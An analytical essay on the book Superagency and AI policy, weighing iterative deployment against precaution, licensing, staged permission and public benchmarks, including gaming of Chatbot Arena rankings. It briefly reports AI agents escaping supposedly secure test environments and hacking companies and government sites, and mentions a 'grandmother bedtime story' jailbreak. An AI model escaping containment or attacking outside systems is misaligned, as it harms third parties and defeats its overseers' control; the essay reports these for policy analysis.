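# Superagency on AI regulation: precaution, benchmarks and “Law Is Code”

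## The book and its alternative to early AI rules

*Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* is a book by the technology investor Reid Hoffman and the journalist Greg Beato about how societies should adopt artificial intelligence. Hoffman and Beato want companies to release AI systems to the public early, watch how people use them and fix what goes wrong, with lawmakers stepping in as evidence builds up. The rival approach is to set the rules first, so that a developer must satisfy an official body before it trains or releases a system. Governments were choosing between the two when the book came out on 28 January 2025. The European Union had passed its AI Act the year before, and Donald Trump had just repealed Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, on the first day of his new term.

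Hoffman helped build the payments company PayPal, co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and now invests in technology companies, many of them in AI. Beato has written for the New York Times, Wired, Reason and Slate, among others, according to the notes to *Greg Beato on superagency, AI, and the cognitive industrial revolution* (2025), an episode of Hoffman's podcast Possible on which they discussed the book. Hoffman narrates the introduction in the first person, and he supplied much of the policy detail in interviews during the week of publication. Beato may not agree with all of those details.

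### Superagency and the four camps

*Superagency* defines agency as a person's ability to make choices and influence the course of their own life. Superagency is the book's term for the gains that spread through society when millions of people acquire the same new technological power at once. Hoffman explained the difference with cars in a radio interview, Marketplace's *“Superagency” explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025). A car lets its owner drive places. Once doctors have cars too, they can make home visits, so a family whose sick grandparent cannot travel benefits from a car it does not own. Similarly, a patient benefits when a radiologist reads a scan with an AI's help, even if the patient never uses the AI.

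In Masters of Scale's podcast interview *Reid Hoffman on AI 'Superagency'*, Hoffman acknowledged that the change also has drawbacks. He said that the car took something from the drivers of horse carriages, and that a telephone lets other people reach its owner as well as letting the owner reach them. Still, if much of a technology's benefit comes from other people's use of it, a rule that keeps it in the hands of a few deprives even those who would never have used it of that benefit.

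Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy challenged this picture from the audience at *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, a public conversation with Hoffman held by the Council on Foreign Relations that same week. Rotenberg cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that innovation does not inherently tend to benefit people broadly and that its gains concentrate unless political institutions protect the public. Hoffman replied that wealth was concentrated before industry too, and that products made for hundreds of millions of people reach everyone in the same form, so the head of Apple and an Uber driver carry the same iPhone. That is a fair point about access, but it doesn't answer most of Acemoglu's argument, since the driver and the chief executive have very different shares of the money phones have earned.

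Hoffman and Beato sort the wider debate into four camps that want different things from government. Doomers think AI could destroy humanity and want governments to stop it. Gloomers think AI is inevitable and will turn out badly, with heavy job losses; they favour official oversight, according to Kirkus Reviews' *SUPERAGENCY*. Zoomers want as much AI as possible, as fast as possible, and want government out of the way. Bloomers, among whom Hoffman counts himself, also want speed, but with protection against particular dangers and further rules based on experience. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, described Bloomers as driving forward while tapping the brakes in its coverage of one of Hoffman's talks.

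Zoomers and Bloomers both favor permissionless innovation as the default, meaning that anyone may build and release new technology without prior official approval, but they disagree about what should happen next. Hoffman said on Masters of Scale that he is not a Zoomer because he does not expect technology to turn out well unless people steer it. He also thinks people have handled technological transitions badly since the printing press.

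The scheme is useful, but it combines two separate questions, how well a person expects AI to turn out and how much control they want before release. Many people fit none of the four groups. For example, someone can expect enormous medical benefits from AI and still want the few most powerful systems to require a licence.

### Release, observe, correct, then legislate

The Bloomers' method is iterative deployment, a term *Superagency* takes from OpenAI. A developer releases an imperfect system to a large and varied public. The developer and everyone else then observe how people use it, including in ways nobody planned. The developer corrects the faults that turn up and releases it again. Legislation comes last, and covers the harms that experience has shown to be real and that companies have not dealt with themselves. Hoffman's model is the seatbelt, which government forced on a reluctant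 car industry once cars were already on the road. He thinks some knowledge about safety does not exist beforehand: "You only really discover by going down the road."

In *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, the book's introduction, Hoffman and Beato give two main reasons for working in this order. One is that nobody can design the future in advance. They recall that labour experts in 1961 warned of a growing class of permanently unemployed people, and that congressional subcommittees in the mid-1960s held hearings on whether mainframe computers threatened privacy and free will. American unemployment was lower when they wrote than it had been in 1961. Optimists were also wrong, for example in predicting flying cars. They conclude that society has to discover the future collectively, and that a method that can adapt to new evidence works better than a master plan drawn up by experts and regulators.

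One might put less weight on this than *Superagency* does. If experts cannot foresee which harms will come, they also cannot foresee whether those harms will be slow enough to notice and mild enough to repair, and iterative deployment depends on both.

The other reason Superagency gives is that bans are hard to coordinate. Groups compete, so it is hard for a company to hold back while its rivals advance, and harder still for a country. The book compares global agreement to herding cats that are armed and have different gods. The temptation to defect grows as the technology becomes more powerful. Superagency concludes that the surest protection against a bad future is to build a better one that makes the bad one harder to reach.

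This is a strong argument against a worldwide ban. It is much weaker against a rule that one country can enforce on its own companies, such as a duty to test a system before release. It also doesn't show that delay is worthless. Hoffman himself told the Council on Foreign Relations that American export controls on chips were slowing China down, though not stopping it.

### The oversight Hoffman accepted in January 2025

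Hoffman's answers in the week of publication do not support classing him as an opponent of regulation. When the chair of the Council on Foreign Relations event asked what he would do if he were in charge of AI regulation, he started with extreme harms from rogue states, terrorists, and cybercriminals who might take down the electricity grid. He wanted specific protection against those harms without first waiting for experience.

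His next proposal was that every developer of large models should have a safety plan and a security plan, know which bad outcomes it is testing for, and be able to tell the government what it has learned. He also wanted developers to do red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find out how it fails, and told Marketplace that officials should be able to call a company and ask to see the results. For most other worries he proposed monitoring and discussion. He would reserve bans for very bad harm at scale, and he preferred rules about particular applications to rules about the underlying technology. He also saw a need for treaties on autonomous weapons.

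Much of this matched Biden's executive order, which Hoffman called "very well developed and handled". He praised its attention to security plans, red-teaming and the monitoring of very large systems, and hoped the new administration would keep the safety-testing part. Trump's repeal did not worry him much, because he expected the vast majority of the leading companies to continue these practices voluntarily. A critic of the industry would want more assurance than his prediction.

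Hoffman was stricter than many technology investors about open model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it. Hoffman had spent eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, and he supports open source. But he argued that weights are different, because outsiders can read open-source code and make it safer, while published weights give them a useful tool but no analytic benefit. He also argued that a malicious user could rework the model to give advice on making anthrax. The claim about analysis goes too far, since researchers outside the big companies do use open weights to study how models work. His caution still follows from his own method, iterative deployment. A company can correct a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied,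 so it cannot carry out the method's third step on those copies.

For everyday harms, Hoffman favored a different approach. When lawmakers want to keep terrorist violence off social media, he said, their instinct is to order something like a fifteen-minute delay on posts. Hoffman would have them define a measurement, require the company's auditors to check it, and set penalties that rise with the number of viewers: almost nothing for a single showing, a charge at 10,000 viewers, and another at 100,000. The company would then find its own way to avoid the charges. This approach suits harms that come in small, countable units. Hoffman presumably lists catastrophic misuse separately because the harm from an engineered pathogen can't be divided that way.

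He opposed making developers get a regulator's approval before going ahead, which he thought was too slow for software. It is therefore more accurate to say he was against prior approval in most cases than against regulation. He wanted officials to check that a company's safety tests were good enough, but he did not tell Marketplace what they could do if the tests fell short.

### Hoffman's stake, and the quality of the argument

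Hoffman has a large financial and reputational stake in the companies that such rules would bind. By his own account in the introduction, he was among the first philanthropic supporters of OpenAI in 2015, led the first investment round in its for-profit arm in 2019 and sat on its board from 2019 to early 2023. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI in 2022 and invests in other AI companies through the venture capital firm Greylock. He launched Manas AI, a drug-discovery company, the day before the book appeared. By mid-2026 he was an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*.

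He writes that some readers will take his optimism for hype and his idealism for an effort to make money. He answers that he invests because he believes AI can do profound good, and that he stays alert to its dangers because he wants it to succeed.

That may well be true, and it answers a charge of insincerity. But a sincere investor can still overrate the benefits and underrate the risks, which is the more serious worry. Readers can assess the coordination argument for themselves, whoever makes it. They have to take more on trust when Hoffman says that academics generally do not understand AI at scale and that people from industry must therefore help shape the rules. Even his caution about open weights happens to suit OpenAI and other companies that sell access to closed models. None of this makes him wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people without a stake.

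Kirkus Reviews was more critical of the book's reasoning, finding industry-friendly ideas supported by hasty generalisations and false dichotomies. The reviewer singled out its defence of tolerable risk, which notes that laws against robbery do not guarantee that nobody gets mugged, and objected that robbery law and the regulation of language models are vastly different domains. Hoffman had heard the complaint about oversimplification before publication. He told Marketplace that he had asked AI systems to criticise the draft as a historian of technology would, and that most of the criticism was that he was too simple about the steam engine. He defended this by saying that a historian would need 400 pages on the steam engine, and he was writing four. That is reasonable for an illustration, but the book also relies on its historical cases as evidence that early fears about technology usually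 prove wrong.

### The September 2026 essay

Twenty months later, the setting had changed. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026), Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed who sits on the board of a political group that backs AI guardrails, wrote that AI agents had escaped from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. He also wrote that a researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI's own builders think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for slower progress on the most powerful models, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories and government safety requirements. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the slower pace and the evaluators.

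Hoffman (2026) applauded both men in *AI for All Americans* and wrote that AI carries "genuine existential risk". In January 2025 he had called killer robots a very remote possibility and said that AI was more likely to reduce the dangers to humanity, for example by helping against pandemics. The introduction had listed pauses among the measures that would not help, and he had told the Council on Foreign Relations that he would not slow development while society worked out its rules. He also changed his view of who should do the checking, from a company's own auditors to independent evaluators on the premises. A sign of this change came in July 2026, when he wrote that AI helps cyberattackers before it helps defenders, and that the dangerous years in between had already begun.

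He still opposed a moratorium. He thought it would need an unrealistic degree of global cooperation, and that if the well-intentioned stopped, power would pass to less accountable actors, including China. He criticised extreme accelerationists about as strongly, saying that they treat any friction as intolerable and have little to offer a worker who loses a job in 2027. He still favours a middle position and wants ordinary people to have the benefits soon. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, in *Сооснователь LinkedIn призвал власти сосредоточиться на пользе ИИ* (2026), summarised a Washington Post interview in which he floated free AI assistants to help Americans with health, education and legal questions. He also urged a more measured approach to calls for a slowdown, arguing that AI can also strengthen cyberdefence and speed up vaccines.

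Hoffman's position on data centres changed more abruptly. At Davos in January 2026, in Masters of Scale's *AI’s new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*, he called opposition to building them in America "stupid thinking". In April he said that rising electricity costs had no correlation with data centres, according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026). By September he was attributing much the same claim to the extreme accelerationists and citing a 20% rise in electricity costs that data centres had caused in places like New Jersey. He now wants the communities that will live beside a data centre to decide whether it is built and on what terms, though he still thinks they lose by refusing to negotiate.

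The incidents of that summer raise a problem for iterative deployment that the essay's support for pacing does not settle. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the incidents happened during research and testing, before the public had access to the models. Badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. Iterative deployment relies on learning from users after release, which cannot happen at that stage. Hoffman supported red-teaming from the start, and it does take place before release, but in these incidents the testing itself caused the harm. Independent evaluators inside the laboratories might have noticed that the experiments were unsafe if they had had the authority to examine how a company runs its tests as well as the results.

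## The case against the precautionary principle and licensing

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against possible harm before anyone has proven it. The rules differ so much that a good argument against one may not apply to another. A weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Monitoring or a warning label could satisfy it. The strong version reverses the burden of proof, so nobody may begin an activity until they have shown it to be safe. Some writers would reverse the burden only where the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, and leave everything else to ordinary law.

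Hoffman and Beato reject the strong version of the precautionary principle. Jorge Arango (2025), who reviewed *Superagency* favourably, describes their target as the assumption that a technology is dangerous by default and needs constraining. When Marketplace asked Hoffman about controlling a technology until it is proven safe beyond a reasonable doubt, he compared this to refusing to drive to the supermarket until someone proves that nothing can go wrong on the way. But he complained only that precaution "can be taken way too far", and he wanted early action against rogue states and terrorists. His objection doesn't apply to the Rio version, and he accepts something close to the version limited to catastrophes.

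The policy analyst Adam Thierer (2014) drew the same contrast a decade earlier in *Permissionless Innovation*. He describes the precautionary principle as the belief that developers must prove an innovation will cause no harm, even to existing norms and traditions. Under permissionless innovation, people may experiment unless those who want to restrict an invention make a compelling case that it will bring serious harm.

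This compares permissionless innovation only with the most demanding form of precaution. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer himself accepts strict advance controls where harm would be, for example, irreversible or catastrophic, and he thinks autonomous weapons already qualify. For most other AI, he would rely on the courts, product recalls and consumer law, which mainly apply after something has gone wrong. Hoffman is less permissive, since he wants safety plans and red-teaming from every large developer now. Both men allow precaution against catastrophe. The remaining dispute is over which AI systems could cause one and how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

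### Foreseeing, finding and correcting harms

The case for releasing first depends on five premises: harms are hard to foresee, use reveals them, developers can correct them in time, delay loses benefits, and national limits push development to other countries.

Few people dispute that harms are hard to foresee in detail. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that regulators of fast-moving technology have to write rules before the questions those rules answer have settled. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, largely agrees in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help make biological weapons, but much less clear what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risk.

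But a government can know what kind of harm to expect long before it knows the details. In January 2025, Hoffman himself named cybercriminals who might take down the electricity grid. That was more than a year before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model made the cyber risk undeniable, in Amodei's view. A regulator that knows the kind of harm can require tests for it and improve them later. Hoffman responds by permitting early, narrow rules for the worst dangers, but this gives up the premise in the cases where it matters most.

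The next premise is that use reveals harms, and the main example is ChatGPT. Early versions stated falsehoods and answered some prompts inappropriately. According to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Superagency*, those faults could only surface through large-scale use. Thierer adds that rules written beforehand miss harms nobody anticipated.

This works best for common faults that users have a reason to report. Someone who gets useful help with a cyberattack will not report it, and a slow effect, such as people losing a skill they no longer practise, won't show up in the first few months. According to Shortform, Hoffman and Beato advise developers to start with limited groups of users, set measures of success and failure, and be ready to withdraw a system. This sensible advice amounts to staged permission, with the developer deciding when to move to the next stage.

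I would put the least weight on the premise that errors can be corrected in time.

Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Hoffman and Beato rely on the difficulty of anticipating effects, but the difficulty of managing them later counts against their argument. Companies also need a motive to correct problems. Shortform's counterexample is social media, which grew with little oversight while competition for advertising money rewarded content that provoked outrage. Hoffman's own example, the seatbelt, has the same problem, because carmakers resisted fitting it until the law required them to.

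### What the car record shows

Hoffman says that iterative deployment worked for cars, and official statistics allow a rough test of that claim. The figures below come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), except the 2025 estimate, which comes from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

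| Year | US road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1925 | 20,771 | 16.98 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The death rate per mile fell by 77% between 1921 and 1966, when Congress authorised federal safety standards for cars. This supports Hoffman, because most of the improvement came before those standards. However, the rate rose by 12% in the five years before Congress acted, and it has fallen by 80% since. The average yearly decline was about 3.2% before 1966 and 2.7% afterwards, so the totals don't show an obvious break that would support either side.

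They also can't separate innovation by carmakers from everything else that was changing. States were licensing drivers and setting road rules well before 1966. The CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* credits the later decline to better vehicles, better roads and laws on driver behaviour, and the National Safety Council's *Deaths by Cause* gives much of the credit to the government response of the 1960s. Even specialists with better data struggle to separate these causes. Maheshri and Winston's *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* argues that researchers have to choose between identifying what causes accidents and asking limited questions about policy.

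An inventor, a federal standard and state laws all contributed to the lives seatbelts saved. Only about 11% of Americans wore one in 1981, fifteen years after the federal acts, so belts were still saving few lives. According to the CDC, use began to rise after states started making it compulsory in 1984, and it reached 68% by 1997.

The learning also took many lives. The Federal Highway Administration's yearly counts add up to almost 1.5 million deaths on American roads from 1900 to 1965. The country could keep learning because each crash killed only a few people. A single disaster that killed a similar number would not have left decades to improve the design.

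Congress created a useful middle course for cars. American carmakers certify that their own models meet binding federal standards, without prior approval of each model, and the regulator can order a recall. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) presents this system as able to support both safety and innovation. The car precedent therefore reasonably supports doing without pre-approval but gives little support to relying on voluntary commitments.

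### Pandemics and the price of delay

Hoffman's strongest moral argument is that people lose benefits while they wait. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he could already foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone that would be better than today's average family doctor and cost less than $5 an hour to run. He blames the suffering that occurs before it arrives on those who could have built it sooner. Thierer makes a similar point about the early internet, which was closed to commerce until 1989. Online trade and new services flourished after the restriction ended, and nobody had been able to see beforehand what it was preventing.

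The internet example is not clear-cut, because the early network was a government-funded research project whose users were bound by the funder's conditions. Delay also only postpones many benefits, although patients who die in the meantime never receive them.

Hoffman extends the argument to existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). He told Marketplace that AI is the only way he can think of to detect a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 and develop vaccines quickly enough. If so, precaution against killer robots would raise the risk from disease. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the objection more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks.

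Sunstein's objection defeats the strong precautionary principle, but it doesn't favour release. If the principle forbids delay because delay might worsen a pandemic, it also forbids release because release might help someone start one. Amodei expects that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks. A government could restrict the release of general-purpose models while leaving vaccine researchers free to use them. Sunstein also defended a narrower principle for catastrophes. Given his objection, governments have to compare the risks of acting with the risks of waiting.

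Hoffman's usual test for risk is not enough for that comparison. He told Fortune (2025) that he doesn't worry much about a risk if it is about as likely as a crash on the drive to the airport. But the probability needs to be multiplied by the size of the loss, and a car crash is a small loss compared with a pandemic.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying a system for a year means losing 10 units of benefit, and that safety work during the year cuts the chance of a 1,000-unit loss from 2% to 0.5%. The expected loss falls from 20 to 5, a reduction of 15, so the delay is worthwhile. Now suppose the chance starts at 1% and falls to 0.25%. The safety work again removes three quarters of the risk, but the expected loss falls by only 7.5, so the delay is not worthwhile. With these benefits and losses, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than one percentage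 point.

Hoffman's pandemic argument can be added to the same calculation. If the delay also raised the chance of an equally large pandemic by 0.6 percentage points, the expected loss from waiting would rise by 6 units to 16, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile even in the first case. His argument could therefore be decisive, but only with an estimate of how much a particular delay would hold back pandemic defence, which he did not give Marketplace. The calculation also counts a loss of 1,000 as exactly a hundred times as bad as a loss of 10. Anyone who thinks society could not recover from the larger loss should be willing to accept a larger expected loss from waiting to avoid it.

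The remaining premise is that national limits shift development elsewhere, which would reduce the risk a delay removes. If developers beyond the law's reach account for half of the danger in the first case, the saving drops from 15 to 7.5 and waiting is no longer worthwhile. Hoffman has told European leaders that America and China are playing a football match in which the European Union wants to be the referee, and that the referee never wins. Winter and Bullock also accept in *Radical Optionality* that overly strict rules could drive development to places with less oversight.

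A company can escape a limit on training by moving its laboratory, whereas a condition on release applies to everyone who wants to sell in the regulated market, wherever they built the system. Such a condition would not stop a hostile government from developing its own model, but it would protect the public from carelessly made products, which is a large part of what safety rules are for.

### Licensing from 2023 to 2026

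Under a licensing regime, developers need official approval before they train or release a system. In September 2023 two American senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a framework that included one. An independent body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents.

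The framework did not become law. The senators later introduced a bill that requires developers to disclose information about their systems to the government, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has proposed a regime closer to strong precaution, which would license the most advanced general-purpose systems and make the developer prove that each one is suitable for release.

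According to Kirkus Reviews, *Superagency* compares the regulation of language models with the licensing of doctors and lawyers, and observes that no regulation can eliminate risk. This is true but a weak argument against licensing. States license doctors, even though some licensed doctors harm their patients, because the requirement makes harm less likely. The same reasoning could justify licensing AI developers.

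A better objection is that licensing protects the companies that already lead. In Shortform's summary, Hoffman and Beato argue that large corporations can afford to comply while smaller firms and academic researchers cannot. Dickinson adds that a badly designed rule benefits a few big companies while spreading its costs thinly over everyone else, so those companies have the most reason to influence how it is written.

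A government can reduce the first problem by licensing only the most powerful systems, which few small firms can afford to build. This doesn't reduce the second problem, because the leading laboratories would still have the expertise and the motive to shape the tests. But social media became concentrated in a few companies without any licensing, so leaving an industry alone doesn't guarantee competition.

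Amodei's change of position matters here because he first held a view close to Hoffman's. In 2025 Anthropic supported California and New York laws requiring transparency from developers, on the theory that disclosure would produce the evidence for better-targeted rules. By June 2026 Amodei thought that evidence was available. He proposed that frontier models, the most capable ones, go through technical testing and auditing, as aircraft do under the Federal Aviation Administration. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

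This follows Hoffman's preferred order of experience before legislation, but it ends in prior approval, which he opposed for software. Supporters of iterative deployment can't dismiss it as regulation by imagination. Dickinson's warning about incumbents does apply, because Anthropic is one of the companies that would help shape the system and could afford to comply with it.

According to LawAI, a legal research institute, a 2026 executive order from the Trump administration called for the National Security Agency to lead voluntary testing of models' offensive cyber abilities before deployment. Senior officials had considered going further, with mandatory licensing in the style of the Food and Drug Administration.

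The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint for giving CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, the legal power to block frontier AI releases. It concludes that this power would be only as effective as the agency's capacity allowed. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. Without them, it would have to delay safe systems or approve dangerous ones without proper review.

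Encode, an AI policy group, reports two other objections. Requiring approval before release could breach the First Amendment's ban on prior restraint if courts treat models as speech. It would also lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that the public and independent experts cannot examine.

Incidents in 2026 have made that second objection more serious. Models entered real outside systems during tests before their public release, so an approval required only at release would have come too late, as would learning from users. A longer wait before release could even lead to more testing of this kind. A licensing regime designed to prevent such incidents would set conditions for the tests themselves, such as checking that a simulated network is cut off from the internet.

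### Permission that loosens with experience

Much of the argument against licensing assumes that approval is a single decision made before anyone has used the product, but approval could come in stages. A state could, for example, let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians would review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they would check a weekly sample.

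The developer would need permission to start, so this would not be permissionless innovation. But the scheme would produce the evidence from real use that Hoffman and Beato want, and a physician could still stop a bad prescription in the first stage. It would also answer much of the objection that regulators must know everything in advance, since the state would only have to decide that the first, closely supervised stage was safe enough.

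Acne cream is an easy starting point, and 500 patients are too few to reveal rare harms. Even if no patient had a serious reaction, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about six in a thousand. For a riskier drug, a state would want more patients at each stage and a clear rule for tightening the checks again if the results were bad.

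## Public tests and benchmarks as accountability

Staged permission works only if somebody measures the results at each stage and acts on them. Hoffman and Beato would leave much of the measuring to the AI industry and the public. They want developers to compete on benchmarks, standardised tests that anyone can use to score and compare AI systems. According to Arango, Hoffman proposes benchmarking as a first step, before lawmakers draft anything new.

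### A target that rises

The *Superagency* chapter “Testing, Testing 1, 2, ∞” covers public tests and benchmarks. According to SoBrief's summary of the book, the argument starts with AI developers' love of testing. Third parties write the tests, and developers publicly enter their systems in what becomes a "communal Olympics". Every published score gives rivals something to beat, so the target keeps rising, whereas complying with a rule only requires developers to meet a fixed minimum.

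Suppose a law required every model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests. A company that reached 95% could stop there. On a public ranking, the same company would want 97% if a rival had 96%. This is the best part of the argument, but a ranking sets no minimum. If the safest model on the market refused only 60% of dangerous requests, it would still come first. A government can use both, as the American government does for cars. Federal standards set the minimum, and published crash-test ratings reward carmakers for exceeding it.

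The target also rises only when somebody builds a harder test. Benchmarks saturate when the leading systems all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* cites GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written in late 2023, as a test that lasted well, and it lasted about two years. It was expensive to make because many experts had to review each question. Hoffman and Beato's contest therefore needs somebody to keep paying for new tests, and a company has little reason to fund one that its own model will fail.

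### Tests that decide who is liable

Hoffman had suggested a much stronger use of tests in *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (May 2023), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him who should be liable if a language model helps somebody build a bomb. Hoffman answered that AI regulation should ultimately include "a set of testing harnesses", meaning software that runs a collection of prompts through a model and checks the answers. The model's maker would be responsible for failures inside the test set, and the individual user for anything outside it.

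He knew that users would find ways around the safeguards, such as asking for an explosives recipe in the form of a bedtime story their grandmother used to tell. Under his scheme, a developer whose model had passed an extensive test would not be held responsible for every new trick. He added that developers should be liable wherever they can protect people much better than people can protect themselves. For instance, an assistant should not book a holiday without asking first.

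Under this scheme, a company knows what it must do and a court can check whether it did. But a company that has passed the test set has no reason to keep improving, which is the same fault that *Superagency* finds in compliance. When Cowen asked whether the standard would break down as knowledge of such tricks spread, Hoffman called it an arms race, like cybersecurity. The test set would then have to keep growing, and he did not say who would add to it. Developers would want it to stay small, since users become responsible for every danger it leaves out. This would serve the victims of a bomb poorly, because they could sue only the bomber.

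### Measuring, informing and enforcing

A test can measure a system, inform the public about it, or trigger a consequence such as a fine or a blocked release, and it may do one of these without the others. Accountability requires someone to answer for a bad result to someone else who can impose consequences, so a measurement that stays in a company's files is not enough. Hoffman wanted more than private measurement, and in Fortune (2023) he praised Biden's order for making developers share safety-test results with the government.

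Publishing test results can hold companies accountable if readers can punish a bad score. Shortform reports that Hoffman and Beato expect companies with poor safety records to lose credibility and market share. That is plausible when the fault hurts the customer, since a law firm that learns that a model invents court cases can buy a different one. It is much less plausible when the fault hurts strangers, because a model that would help a terrorist make a pathogen may still serve its customers well. Customers also need alternatives. Shortform cites the journalist Kashmir Hill, who tried in 2019 to avoid five large technology companies and found it nearly impossible to function online.

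Companies also have much control over what the public sees. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that developers' press releases and blog posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers for comparing models. Developers choose which results to highlight in these posts and releases. Abdu and Jacobs, writing in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, add that companies help design and market the evaluations. They argue that describing these evaluations in the language of technical standards lends legitimacy to the companies' expertise. The third parties the book relies on are often less independent of the companies than the term suggests.

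### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, created in 2023, comes closer to the book's ideal than most benchmarks because outsiders run it, the public writes the questions, and new models keep joining. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The organisers convert the votes into ratings and publish them on a leaderboard.

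The ratings rest on a formula for the chance that model A beats model B, where R_A and R_B are their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points raises the chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. The organisers' software looks for the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. Two models' ratings can therefore be compared even if the models were never matched against each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The method also assumes that the votes behind each rating are a fair sample of how that model performs.

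Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that Arena's practices broke this assumption. They examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Some providers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard leading up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, so they had both inside knowledge and a stake in the outcome.

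As an experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Arena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't rebut the criticism, because a company that enters several copies and keeps the highest score is exploiting that noise.

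### What the best of 27 is worth

A simple case shows the size of the advantage. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance around the true rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations, or 20 points, too high. Under the formula, a 20-point lead over an equally good rival raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. A reader would hardly notice that difference in use, but it can move a model several places up a crowded ranking.

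A spread of 10 points is realistic for a lightly tested model. Against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, the standard deviation is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 10 points at about 1,200 votes. If the winning variant collects another 2,000 votes after release and Arena pools them with the first 1,200, the expected excess falls from 20 points to about 7.5. If Arena dropped the earlier votes instead, the expected excess would disappear at once.

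This supports Arena on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes come in. The rough method above gives about 14 points if each of the 50 variants had 3,000 votes, which is close to Arena's estimate.

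However, variants are rarely identical, and Arena thinks that helping a company find its best one helps everybody. That is true if voters' taste matches what users need and the company then releases the version that won. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that companies release the winning version.

They also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which companies can use for training. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that a live Arena score would improve as much. It still shows how a developer can raise a model's score on a test without improving the model in general.

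The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few providers and found no academic laboratory using it. Arena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

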